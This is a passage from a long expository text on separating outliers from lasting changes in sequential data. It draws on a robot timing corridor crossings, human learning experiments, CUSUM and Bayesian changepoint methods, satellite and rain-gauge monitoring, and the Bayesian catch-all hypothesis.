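where σ_μ² is the variance of the robot's estimate of the mean and σ_N² is the variance of individual crossings around the true mean. (In a Kalman filter this is the fraction P/S.) An estimate based on n crossings has τ = 1/(n + 1), so four crossings give 0.2 and a thousand give about 0.001.

Now let Ω be the probability that a rare event produced the latest observation. In an environment where the only rare events are changes, such an event makes the old estimate worthless. The best estimate of the new mean is then the observation itself, which means a learning rate of 1. If no rare event occurred, which has probability 1 − Ω, the right rate is still τ. The average is

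Ω × 1 + (1 − Ω) × τ = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ.

Where the only rare events are outliers, the right rate after one is 0, and the average is

Ω × 0 + (1 − Ω) × τ = τ(1 − Ω).

With τ = 0.2 and Ω = 0.9, these rates are 0.92 and 0.02. If a new robot has made four crossings, expects 60 seconds and observes 85, it would raise its estimate to 83 seconds in the first environment and 60.5 in the second. A more surprising observation increases Ω in both environments, which pushes the first rate towards 1 and the second towards 0. An agent therefore can't use surprise alone to decide how much to learn.

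The corridor can produce both outliers and changes, so neither formula applies to it directly. After the first slow crossing, the probability of a change is 9 percent, and a robot with a thousand logged crossings should move its estimate by about 9 percent of the 25-second error, to 62.3 seconds. This is the average of the means under the two explanations, weighted by probability, although the mean is not 62.3 seconds under either one. The detour takes 70 seconds, well above this estimate, so the robot should use the corridor again. That crossing will also show which explanation is right.

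The 85-second crossing changes the robot's uncertainty much more than its estimate. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, use a model of learning in which uncertainty increases whenever the possible explanations of an observation lead to different predictions. In the corridor, the explanations' predictions now differ by 25 seconds, and the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.16 to about 7.3 seconds. If the robot summarises its beliefs as a single bell curve, the next crossing will have a weight of about 0.68 instead of 0.001, so it can move the estimate a long way.

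A recent proposal relies mainly on this postponement and does not use the rates. Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, start from the difficulty of telling whether one large error comes from a change or a bad reading. After such an error, their algorithm prepares to reduce its confidence in the old estimate and in observations by the same factor. It applies the reduction only at the next step, then keeps or cancels it depending on how surprising the next observation is. In simulations that mixed outliers and changes, no tested setting of a standard adaptive Kalman filter was better than the algorithm at both following changes and staying steady after outliers. A Bayesian model with privileged information about the task followed changes better but was less steady after outliers. The evidence comes from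 one simulated task, estimating a single mean, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work in a real corridor.

### The cannon task

People adjust their learning as the two formulas require, at least when they know which kind of rare event to expect. Nassar and colleagues tested this with a video game. A cannon at the centre of a circle fires one ball per trial, and the player places a shield on the circle beforehand to block it. During the test the cannon is invisible, so the player has to infer its aim from where earlier balls landed.

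Each of the 39 participants played 240 trials in each of two conditions, in blocks of 60. In the changepoint condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed except for a 14 percent chance on each trial of swinging to a random new angle. In the oddball condition (psychologists often call an outlier an "oddball"), the aim drifted slightly from trial to trial, and 14 percent of the balls landed at random anywhere on the circle. A ball far from the shield was equally surprising in both conditions, but it showed where the next ball was likely to go only in the changepoint condition.

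The experimenters measured learning as the distance a participant moved the shield divided by the distance by which the last ball had missed the shield's centre. In a regression, surprise had almost no effect on this fraction when averaged over the two conditions (coefficient 0.03, standard error 0.03), but the interaction between surprise and condition had a coefficient of 0.71 (standard error 0.07). Surprise increased learning when it signalled a change and reduced it when it signalled an oddball, so the two effects nearly cancelled in the average. In an experiment with only the changepoint condition, surprise would have appeared simply to increase learning.

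Participants also wore scalp electrodes to record the P300, a positive voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after an event. Earlier experiments had suggested that this brain signal might control how much people learn. To keep the signal from reflecting pleasure or disappointment, the experimenters varied the shield's size at random and revealed it only after the ball had landed, so players didn't know at first whether they had blocked the shot.

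The P300 was larger after surprising balls in both conditions. On a given trial, a larger P300 predicted a bigger move of the shield in the changepoint condition and a smaller one in the oddball condition. Participants whose learning differed more between the conditions tended to show a larger reversal in what the P300 predicted (a correlation of 0.54). The P300 thus behaves like a measure of surprise that some later process in the brain must interpret. The team also looked for a signal that directly distinguished changepoints from oddballs and found none that survived statistical correction, though there may be one that scalp electrodes don't pick up.

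### Pupils and perception

*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* (Li, Marble and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same laboratory, reports a similar reversal in how pupil dilation relates to learning. In each trial, the 63 participants saw two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both colours from memory and then predicted the next pair. The changepoint and oddball conditions each lasted 120 trials, and the rate of changes or oddballs was 0.15 for each patch. Pupils dilated more after surprising colours in both conditions. Larger dilations went with more learning in the changepoint condition and less in the oddball condition, although the second relationship was weaker.

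Li and colleagues think that arousal marks a switch of mental context. A changepoint requires one switch, to a new state that lasts, but an oddball requires two, because the person must return to the old state before predicting the next colour. They therefore predicted that the pupil would dilate a second time after an oddball, even with nothing surprising on the screen. They found a modest second dilation, but it came slightly after participants had made their predictions, which was later than expected. They attribute the delay to the pupil's slow response. The brain data only partly matched those from the cannon task. An early, frontal part of the P300 followed surprise, as in that task, but the later part, towards the back of the head, did not.

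Both formulas treat a surprising observation as no less accurate than any other, which may be wrong for human observers. In *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events*, Ward, Simpson and Press (2026) tested the opposite idea, that surprise sharpens perception so people can learn more from a change. They ran six online experiments with about 1,770 participants in all. In the first, 597 people watched striped patches appear around one part of a circle and pressed a key whenever the stripes shifted slightly. Then, without warning, the patches moved a quarter of the way round the circle or the stripes turned by 90 degrees.

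Participants became worse at noticing the shifts. According to the team's statistical model, the odds of detection were about 43 percent lower when the location had certainly changed than when it had not. It made no difference whether the shift came 50 or 300 milliseconds after the patch appeared, so there was no sign of a delayed improvement. In later experiments, surprise also made people miss faint rings at the centre of the display that were unrelated to the change. When changes were new to participants, the impairment lasted for several trials. In the fifth experiment, where the location changed every 10 to 20 trials, 198 participants recovered after a single trial.

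These results don't contradict the colour experiment, in which surprise made people's reproductions less biased towards what they had expected. An observer can rely less on expectations and still miss faint details. Ward and colleagues measured whether people detected such details, not how accurately they saw the new location, and they had no outlier condition. If people do see the new location less accurately at first, a learner should still move all the way to the first observation when it is certain that a change has occurred, because it has no better evidence. But it should then give the second observation more than half the weight when averaging the two.

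### People who have to work it out

In the cannon and colour tasks, the experimenters explained each condition beforehand, and the cannon players also practised with the cannon in view. Participants therefore knew whether a rare event would be a change or an oddball, which the robot doesn't know. Still, Li and colleagues report that many of their participants behaved much the same in both conditions.

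In *Experience-driven recalibration of learning from surprising events*, Bakst and McGuire (2023) had people learn from experience what a surprising event meant. In two experiments, with 29 and 63 participants, they tracked where people looked in anticipation of the next event during a perceptual task. Although participants were not told to predict anything, their eye movements came to follow surprising events more closely when those events were informative than when they were not. Participants readjusted when the experimenters reversed the rule without announcing it. They consistently did better when surprising events signaled a change, perhaps because people tend to assume that a striking event is informative or find it hard to ignore.

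The task becomes harder when changes and noise occur together in unknown amounts. Most models of human learning avoid this problem by treating one of the two as known, as Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) tested 70 people with neither known. Participants chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied from trial to trial, in some blocks because the underlying values kept moving and in others because of random scatter. The amounts covered a similar range in both kinds of block, so participants could tell the cause only from the order in which the amounts appeared. People learned faster when the values moved more, as they should. More scatter should have slowed their learning, but it did not, and when the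 values were fairly stable, it made them learn faster. An ideal Bayesian learner reproduced this pattern once the experimenters made its estimates of change and noise coarser, which suggests that people try to separate the two but often mistake noise for change.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), 2,532 people tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The instructions explained that the bird moved about and that wind blew the bags off course, but not how much of each to expect. On average, participants learned faster when the bird moved more, and slower when the wind was stronger. But 349 reacted to wind as though the bird had moved, and 315 made the opposite mistake. Only 526 responded clearly in the right direction to both, by fairly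 strict criteria, and the rest fell into none of these groups.

The instructions may explain the difference from Pulcu and Browning's result, since participants who have heard about the wind know there are two causes to separate. The noise in both experiments was ordinary scatter, present on every trial, unlike the occasional outlier a pedestrian causes. Bakst and McGuire did use outliers, but the surprises in each of their environments were either all informative or all uninformative, whereas the robot may encounter both a pedestrian and a new floor in its corridor on the same morning.

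## Telling a lasting change from a run of outliers

In the last section, the second slow crossing settled the question because the robot had the rates of outliers and changes and was examining one suspicious morning. A robot that watches a corridor for years needs a standing rule for when to report a change. The rule can raise a false alarm, which is a report of change when none has happened, or it can report a real change late. The detection delay is the number of observations between the changepoint and the report. Waiting for more crossings before reporting makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

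### Adding up surprises

The classic rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 in a paper on inspection schemes. The robot keeps a score S, which starts at zero. After each crossing it computes

S = max(0, S + z − k)

and reports a change if S exceeds a threshold. Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the crossing exceeded the old mean, so an 85-second crossing has z = 5. The allowance k makes the score sink during ordinary operation, when z averages zero. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, since otherwise a quiet month would build up a large negative score that a real change would first have to cancel. (A second score with the sign of z reversed would detect a floor that had become faster.)

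Take k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5. If a new floor makes every crossing take 85 seconds, S rises to 4.5 after the first crossing and 9 after the second, so the robot reports the change at the second. The rule also detects smaller changes. If a floor raises the mean from 60 to 62 seconds, no single crossing could reveal the change, but the small excesses add up, and S passes 5 after about 60 crossings on average.

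The threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of error. For normally distributed crossing times without outliers, the averages are roughly these:

| Threshold | Crossings between false alarms | Crossings to detect a 5-second slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 (three days) | 8 |
| 5 | 930 (nine days) | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 (six months) | 16 |

Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and adds only two crossings to the delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, when the designer knows the distributions before and after the change, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result.

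Outliers make false alarms more frequent. A single crossing of 90 seconds has z = 6, which raises S from zero to 5.5 and triggers a false alarm at once. The outliers in the last section occur once a day and last anywhere from 0 to 200 seconds, and more than half exceed the 87.5 seconds needed to trigger an alarm on their own. The robot would then raise a false alarm about every other day instead of every ninth day.

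This happens because the calculation assumes that crossing times follow a bell curve. With k = 0.5, z − k is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the crossing's probability on a floor with a mean of 65 seconds divided by its probability on the old floor. For a 90-second crossing the ratio is about 245, even though such a crossing is practically impossible on either floor under the bell curve. If the model also allows for one outlier in a hundred, an outlier is by far the best explanation on both floors, and the ratio drops to 1.006, so the crossing is almost no evidence about whether the mean has risen to 65.

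A simple repair is to cap z at 3, so that a crossing adds at most 2.5 to the score, whether it takes 90 seconds or an hour. One outlier can then raise an alarm only if S was already above 2.5, which happens about one time in twenty on the old floor. The cap also delays the alarm after a real change. If the floor raises every crossing to 85 seconds, the capped score goes 2.5, 5, 7.5, and the robot reports the change at the third crossing instead of the second. This is still far better than the self-confirming gate, which left slow crossings out altogether.

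### Run lengths

CUSUM yields an alarm but no probability. Adams and MacKay instead compute, after every observation, a probability for each possible run length r, the number of observations since the last changepoint. At each step a run either grows by one or ends, and the hazard rate h is the probability that it ends:

P(r + 1, data up to now) = P(r, earlier data) × π(r) × (1 − h)

P(0, data up to now) = the sum over all r of P(r, earlier data) × π(r) × h

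The factor π(r) is the probability density of the newest observation, predicted from the observations in a run of length r. Dividing all the results by their sum turns them into probabilities. A run length of 0 means the next observation will come from a new distribution, for which the algorithm has only a prior. Because each step needs only the results of the previous one, the robot never has to reread its log.

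The recursion doesn't allow for outliers. It treats every observation as part of either the current run or a new one, so a reading that fits the current run badly must count as evidence for a new one. With the last section's figures, after a thousand ordinary crossings and one of 85 seconds, the recursion gives a 94 percent probability of a change, compared with 9 percent when outliers were included as a possible explanation.

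One ordinary crossing of 61 seconds corrects this error, but a more extreme outlier can cause a lasting one. If the slow crossing took 100 seconds, the odds in favor of a change are about five billion to one. When the next crossing takes 61 seconds, the most probable explanation, at 99.7 percent, is that the floor changed so that crossings took about 100 seconds, then changed again. The robot now estimates the corridor's speed from that one crossing and ignores the thousand earlier ones.

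A common shortcut makes recovery even harder. The number of possible run lengths grows with the log, so Adams and MacKay suggest discarding those in the tail of the distribution whose total probability is below a threshold such as one in 10,000. After the 100-second crossing, the old run's probability falls far below that threshold, and once the program has deleted the run, later evidence cannot restore it.

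### Putting a limit on the loss

False changepoints on each side of an isolated outlier are a general problem, and Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, worked out when they must occur. They study methods that divide a series into segments, each with its own mean. Each observation adds a loss that grows with its distance from its segment's mean, each segment adds a fixed penalty β, and the method picks the division with the lowest total.

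Suppose β = 15 and the loss is the squared distance in standard deviations. Leaving a 90-second crossing in a segment with ordinary ones adds 6² = 36 to the total. Giving it its own segment adds only 30, for two more segments, one for the outlier and one for the crossings after it. The division with the lower total therefore has two false changepoints. Huber's loss, which grows linearly beyond a chosen distance, only raises the distance at which this happens. If the linear part starts at three standard deviations, the 90-second crossing adds 27 and stays with its neighbours, but a 95-second crossing would add 33, so it gets its own segment.

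Fearnhead and Rigaill proved that with any loss that increases without limit, a sufficiently extreme observation ends up in a segment of its own, however large the penalty. Huber's loss is one of these. It limits how far one reading can move an average, but the method compares total losses, and the loss from an extreme reading keeps growing even after its pull on the average has stopped growing.

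They therefore recommend a loss with a ceiling. The simplest is the squared distance up to some limit and a constant beyond it. With the limit at three standard deviations, no crossing can add more than 9 to the total loss, so giving a single outlier its own segment can never reduce the loss enough to offset a penalty of 30. They also proved that the number of crossings in every segment must then exceed β divided by the ceiling, which is 15/9 here, so a segment needs at least two crossings.

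Suppose two slow crossings in a row take exactly 85 seconds each. By the same arithmetic, leaving them with the old crossings costs 18 and starting a new segment costs 15, so the method places a changepoint before them. If a third crossing takes 85 seconds and the times then return to 60, the slow stretch needs a changepoint on each side. The two changepoints cost 30, while treating the three crossings as outliers costs 27, so the method removes the changepoint it had placed. Treating four slow crossings as outliers would cost 36, so the method keeps both changepoints. A designer can raise β to ignore longer runs, but the method will then also miss real changes that last no longer than those runs.

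This approach handles several different outliers in a row better than the capped CUSUM does. Suppose three consecutive crossings take 80, 140 and 110 seconds. The capped score reaches 7.5 and raises an alarm, because it records only that all three were very slow. In the segmentation method, no single new mean fits all three. Starting a new segment adds a penalty of 15, plus at least 18 for the two crossings that don't fit, for a total of at least 33. Leaving all three as outliers adds only 27, so the method doesn't start a new segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill note this weakness in tests of the CUSUM type. They also point out that such tests can't simply adopt the bounded loss. The loss is flat beyond its ceiling, so a large change would add nothing to the score, which is the same fault the self-confirming gate has.

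Their main example is a measurement used in the oil industry, in which a probe records the magnetic response of rock as it descends a borehole. A lasting jump in the readings marks a new layer, and drillers want to know at once so that they can adjust the drill. The raw record also contains short stretches of very low readings. Most earlier studies of these data, including Adams and MacKay's, used a version from which someone had already removed these outliers. Drillers can't do the same, because they need the answer before anyone has cleaned the data.

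Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep the run-length recursion but change how observations update each run's estimates. In ordinary Bayesian updating, an extreme reading can shift a run's estimated mean and spread without limit. Their version gives more extreme readings less weight, and they proved that this bounds the effect of a single contaminated reading on the run's estimates. For common distributions the update still requires only simple algebra, and the method ran more than ten times faster than an earlier robust version.

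They tested it on ten simulated series of 600 observations, with six changepoints and 2 percent outliers. On average, 91 percent of the changepoints it reported were real, against 60 percent for the standard recursion, and it found slightly more of the real ones (88 percent against 83). Its mean delay was 1.6 observations, compared with the standard recursion's 1.1. They describe this as no added delay. The delay did vary widely between series, but ten series are too few to rule out a small increase.

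In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the Dow Jones index fell 150 points within seconds before bouncing back. The standard recursion found three changepoints that day, and the robust one found none. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, prices fell and stayed down, and both versions detected the change. In all these experiments, Altamirano and colleagues set the weights using the complete series. They report that the results hardly depended on this choice, but a robot in its first week would have to set them without the later data.

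### How many repetitions are enough

Every repair so far waits for a second or third unusual reading. Tang and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could avoid waiting, and proved that none can. They assume Huber's contamination model, with ε now the highest possible contamination rate. Their results use three more quantities:

- κ is the size of the change in the mean.
- Δ is the number of observations before the changepoint.
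- α is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The detection delay then passes through four regimes as κ grows. The table leaves out constant factors and measures κ in units of the ordinary scatter, roughly standard deviations. θ describes the tails of the good data. It is 2 for a bell curve and smaller for distributions in which large deviations are more common.

| Size of the change | Order of the delay | Main obstacle |
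|---|---|---|
| Below ε × log(1/ε)^(1/θ), or below 1/√Δ | No reliable detection | Outliers, or too short a history |
| From there up to about 1 | log(Δ/α) / κ² | Ordinary scatter |
| From 1 to log(1/ε)^(1/θ) | log(Δ/α) / κ^θ | Long tails in the good data |
| Larger still | log(Δ/α) / log(1/ε) | Outliers |

In the second regime the robot is averaging out noise, and a change twice as large takes a quarter as long to detect. In the third, long tails make detection time fall more slowly as the change grows. For a bell curve θ is 2, and these two regimes have the same formula. The formula for the last regime doesn't include κ, so a floor that adds a minute to every crossing takes as many crossings to detect as one that adds an hour.

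The reason for this floor on the delay is that outliers can imitate any change, however large. Suppose that pedestrians, whenever they block the robot, happen to cost it exactly as much time as a new surface would. A run of n slow crossings on an unchanged floor then has probability εⁿ, and it has about Δ chances to occur before the real change. To keep the probability of a false alarm below α, the robot must wait until Δ × εⁿ is smaller than α, which means

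n > log(Δ/α) / log(1/ε).

With one outlier in a hundred, a thousand crossings before the change and α = 0.01, this gives 2.5, so the robot needs three slow crossings. With one outlier in ten, it needs five. A larger jump doesn't help, because it is already clear that the crossings were slow, but not why. Each further slow crossing makes coincidence at most about 1/ε times less likely.

This argument is a sketch, and the theorem is slightly weaker. Tang and colleagues proved a lower limit on the delay of order log(1/α) / log((1 − ε)/ε), which does not include Δ. Their own detector achieves the longer delay in the table, so the best possible delay lies between the two. The lower limit is also for the worst case, and a designer who knows how the outliers are distributed can detect a change sooner. In the last section, for example, two similar crossings were enough because outliers spread evenly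 over 200 seconds seldom agree.

In the first regime, some changes remain undetectable however many crossings the robot observes. In a corridor where one crossing in ten is an outlier, a new floor could add 1.4 seconds and leave the overall distribution of crossing times exactly the same. This happens if the outliers before the change fall in the right places on the slow side and those after it fall correspondingly on the fast side. With one outlier in a hundred, outliers can mask a change of at most about 0.13 seconds this way. Real pedestrians have no reason to compensate for a new floor, so a robot will often detect smaller changes than these, but detection isn't guaranteed.

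The other obstacle in this regime is a short history. If the change comes after only a few crossings, the robot has no good estimate of the old mean for comparison. After a hundred crossings, the limit 1/√Δ is a tenth of a standard deviation, or half a second.

Tang and colleagues checked the four regimes by simulation, with 10 percent outliers and a change after 600 of 2,400 observations. Their detector compares the earliest observations with the latest, using medians for short stretches and a robust average for long ones. For changes below a few hundredths of a standard deviation, it raised alarms no more often than when nothing had changed. For larger changes, the detection delay fell steeply, then more slowly, and finally levelled off, with jumps tested up to 100,000 standard deviations.

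The detector requires a value for ε in advance. A cautious designer can assume a high value, but this raises the thresholds and lengthens the delay. The theory also assumes that observations are independent, so it treats three outliers in a row as a coincidence.

### Clouds and felled forest

Satellite monitoring of forests fits these conditions fairly well. Each new image gives a reading for every patch of ground, and felling trees changes the readings for years. Software removes cloudy images but misses some, and a missed cloud produces one strange reading before the series returns to normal. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* applies the run-length recursion to 114 patches in Myanmar, each 30 metres across, between July 2015 and January 2020. Each reading consists of two indices, one for green vegetation and one for moisture,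 and the model accounts for seasonal changes.

Checking every observation as a possible outlier would take too long, so the method runs the ordinary recursion until it detects a possible change, and only then checks the last few observations for an outlier. It deletes any observation with more than a 90 percent probability of being an outlier and continues as though it had never arrived. For comparison, the study had analysts' dates for the first clearing at each site, based on sharper commercial images.

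The ordinary recursion found the clearing at 95 percent of the sites but also produced an average of 0.65 false detections per site. Adding the outlier check reduced false detections to 0.32 per site, but the share of clearings found fell to 87 percent. The check therefore sometimes removed the first evidence of real clearing. Which version is better depends on what happens after an alarm. An agency that sends rangers to every reported site may prefer to use the check, while one that first looks at a better image may prefer to leave it out.

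A simpler method reports a change after three anomalous readings in a row. It found 85 percent of the clearings, with 0.45 false detections per site, and was much quicker to compute. In simulations it detected large changes well but found only 66 to 77 percent of smaller ones, because three consecutive readings seldom all fell outside its limits. An earlier robust version of the recursion found only 2 percent of the clearings, because at its default settings it needed about 25 observations to report a change, and many of the series ended before that. The analysts' dates are uncertain, so small differences between the methods mean little.

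### Outliers that come together

The outlier check in the forest study assumes at most one outlier among the last few observations, which a week of bad weather could make false. The slow cleaning machine causes the same problem in the corridor, because when it delays one crossing, half the time it delays the next one too. Suppose it causes all the delays and they still affect one crossing in a hundred.

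Three slow crossings in a row are enough to trigger the capped CUSUM. If slow crossings were independent, this would happen about once in a million crossings, or every 27 years. With the cleaning machine, it happens about every eight days, even though the share of slow crossings is the same. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent over a thousand crossings, the robot would have to wait for ten slow crossings in a row instead of three.

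A designer therefore can't work out how long to wait from the contamination rate alone. The missing information is in the robot's log, which records how long past delays lasted. If none has lasted more than six crossings, a seventh is strong evidence of something new. But it could still be part of a longer interruption of a kind that hasn't happened before, and an interruption that lasts long enough, like the pallet left in the corridor for three days, is itself a change worth learning.

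### Broken instruments

A broken instrument can keep producing bad readings indefinitely. The faulty clock adds 25 seconds to every crossing, exactly as a slower floor would. No analysis of these crossing times can separate the two explanations, however many crossings the robot makes. The borehole data contain a milder version of this problem. Fearnhead and Rigaill attribute the short stretches of low readings to a malfunctioning probe, while Altamirano and colleagues attribute the outliers in the same record to brief events in geological history, such as floods and earthquakes. Both groups try to ignore these readings when looking for rock layers, so their results don't depend on which explanation is right.

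A second source of information can settle the matter. If the robot is also 25 seconds slow in every other corridor, the likely cause is its clock, whereas a second robot being slow in this corridor would point to the floor. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a dissertation at Oregon State University, examines blocked rain gauges, where such comparisons are necessary. A gauge blocked by dust or debris reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places. The fault therefore produces no surprising readings, and can be detected only when neighbouring gauges record rain.

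The simplest method in the dissertation compares a rain gauge each day with the median of its neighbours. If the median shows rain and the gauge reports zero, the method adds one to a count. The count stays the same on dry days and resets when the gauge records any rain. When the count reaches a set number, the method reports a blockage. Tematelewo tested this and other methods on real rainfall records from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, replacing some gauges' readings with zeros from a chosen day onwards.

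The set number controls the same balance as CUSUM's threshold, and here both errors have a practical cost. A false alarm sends a technician on a wasted journey, and a delay means weeks of missing rain in the records. With one gauge in twenty blocked, the share of the median method's alarms that were false depended on the average delay as follows:

| Average delay | Oklahoma | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
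| 15 days | 65% | 97% |
| 30 days | 22% | 87% |
| 60 days | 3% | 25% |
| 90 days | 0% | 20% |

Tematelewo suggests that Kenya is harder because its stations are fewer and its rain is rarer and more local. A dry gauge next to a wet one may have missed the shower. A method that learns from past data how each gauge relates to its nearest neighbours was much faster. It could keep false alarms below 20 percent and missed blockages below 5 percent with an average delay of about 10 days in Oklahoma and 20 in Kenya. But it needs about a year of records for each station, and it can't check a gauge on a day when any of its chosen neighbours fails to report. In the African network that uses the method, more than half of the stations can't be checked on a typical day for this reason.

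Comparing an instrument with its neighbours is reliable only if most of the neighbours work. NASA's ozone team had this problem when it checked its satellite against a South Pole station whose readings were wrong. A dust storm can also block a whole group of rain gauges on the same day. Once more than half of a gauge's neighbours are blocked, their median is zero, every day looks dry, and the median method can no longer detect the fault. In the corridor, agreement between readings pointed to a real change, but the blocked gauges also agree with one another. Agreement is good evidence of a real change only if the readings don't share a cause of error.

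Tematelewo's remedy is to assess all the gauges together. The method starts by giving every gauge full weight and predicts each gauge's reading from the weighted readings of the others. It then lowers the weights of gauges that disagree with their predictions and repeats the calculation. The weights fall first for gauges on the edge of a blocked group, because these still have working neighbours outside it. As their influence shrinks, the predictions for gauges further in depend more on distant stations, and the method begins to detect the inner faults.

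This helped most with large groups. When eight neighbouring gauges at the edge of the Oklahoma network failed together, the best joint method detected them after an average of 30 days, against 52 for the best method that judged each gauge separately, under the same error limits. In Kenya, it could detect the failure of a group of three at the edge of the network within those limits, which none of the separate methods could, but it took 74 days. No method met the limits for groups of four or five there. Tematelewo suggests including stations from Uganda and Tanzania for gauges near Kenya's borders.

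## Changes that none of the agent's hypotheses describes

A change detector can seem to make the same assumption as a rejection rule. CUSUM also compares every crossing with an old distribution, and it assumes that the new one will have a higher mean and the same scatter. A sceptic could argue that the contrast between outliers and novelty is overstated, because both kinds of method need a reference.

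The self-confirming gate and CUSUM both use the reference, but differently. The gate uses it to decide which crossings count, so no crossing can count against the reference itself. CUSUM tests the reference as a hypothesis, so the slow crossings that the gate would discard add up as evidence against it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They note that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the old distribution, so finding one doesn't necessarily mean that the distribution has shifted.

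This reply works for changes in the mean, but a change detector also makes fixed assumptions. Suppose a new floor leaves the mean at 60 seconds and doubles the standard deviation to 10. CUSUM with a threshold of 5 then raises an alarm after about 27 crossings on average, and it can only report a slowdown, although the mean has not changed. If an engineer resets it after each alarm, it reports about four slowdowns a day. The designer can add tests for scatter, drift or a broken clock, but someone has to think of each one beforehand. Change detection therefore differs from rejection only when the true change is among those the designer thought of.

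### Why a complete list cannot fail

Suppose the designer knows of two states of the corridor, a dry floor with a mean crossing time of 60 seconds and a wet one with a mean of 85. Both have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the robot initially considers them equally probable. The floor is actually in a third state, in which crossings average 74 seconds. A 74-second crossing is about 4.5 times as probable on the wet floor as on the dry one. After ten such crossings, the odds in favor of the wet floor are 3.3 million to one, so the robot is practically certain that crossings average 85 seconds, even though the ten it observed averaged 74.

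Bayes' rule produces this result because it makes the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to 1:

P(Hᵢ | data) = P(Hᵢ) × P(data | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) × P(data | Hⱼ).

In Bayes' rule, the data affect the hypotheses' probabilities only through how well each hypothesis fits relative to the others. If the data become a million times less probable under every hypothesis, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink equally and the probabilities stay the same. "None of these" starts with a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves it at zero. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) point out in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* that the probabilities will converge on the best of the known models, or on several that tie, even when the true model is not among them.

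In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) give an example in which a person notices the problem. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes precautions and 20 percent in one that doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so the rule makes the careless kitchen over three million times as probable. But five out of five is a strange result even for a careless kitchen, and the inspector begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, a possibility her calculation didn't include.

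### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious fix is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 to keep Bayesians open-minded. It needs a probability above zero, which a designer might guess from how often past surprises had unforeseen causes. But Bayes' rule also requires its likelihood, which here is the probability of an 85-second crossing if the cause is something nobody has thought of.

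In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon argues that nobody can supply this number. The catch-all, he writes, stands for every hypothesis that people don't take seriously or haven't yet conceived. Some of these hypotheses would make the evidence certain, but little follows from that about the probability of the evidence under all of them together. Estimating that probability would mean guessing the future history of science.

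The missing number makes a large difference in the corridor. Suppose again that there is one outlier in 100 crossings and one change in 1,000, and that the catch-all has the same prior as a change. If the unlisted causes spread crossing times evenly between zero and an hour, the catch-all's probability after the first slow crossing is about 0.5 percent. If they spread them evenly between 0 and 200 seconds, it is 8 percent. If they produce crossings of around 85 seconds, with the usual scatter, it is 59 percent. The robot has no grounds for preferring any of these assumptions.

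Salmon's own way out is to compare only the theories on the table. The ratio of two posterior probabilities is

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)],

and the catch-all does not appear in it. This is legitimate for choosing between two theories, but it removes the one hypothesis the robot needs here. Salmon's astronomical example has the same gap. Venus shows a full set of phases, which Copernicus's system predicts and Ptolemy's rules out. Yet astronomers could not detect the yearly shift in the positions of the stars that a moving earth should cause, unless the stars were almost unimaginably far away. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun, fitted both observations. Salmon considers it the best theory available until Newton. No comparison of Copernicus with Ptolemy, however careful, would have produced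 it.

### Checking a model without a rival

In 1980 the statistician George Box suggested that statisticians should treat estimation and criticism as separate jobs. In estimation, they assume the model and use Bayes' rule to infer its parameters. In criticism, they question the whole model and calculate how often it would generate data at least as improbable as those observed. This second calculation doesn't involve an alternative model, so they don't need a catch-all hypothesis or its likelihood.

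If the floor is either dry or wet, the average of ten crossings should fall within a few seconds of 60 or 85, because its standard error is only 1.6 seconds. An average of 74 is seven standard errors from the nearer value. Under the model, an average that far off would occur about three times in a trillion, so the robot can conclude that both hypotheses are wrong while still preferring the wet floor to the dry one.

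Many Bayesians dislike this step. Harold Jeffreys had objected decades earlier that tests of this type penalize a hypothesis for failing to predict outcomes that never occurred. Any particular sequence of crossings is also extremely improbable under any model, so improbability alone can't be a reason to drop a model. Box's check avoids this second problem by comparing the data with other data the model could have generated, but the analyst has to decide which features to compare. For instance, a check on the average would miss the floor that doubles the scatter. Running many different checks will catch more changes but also raise more false alarms.

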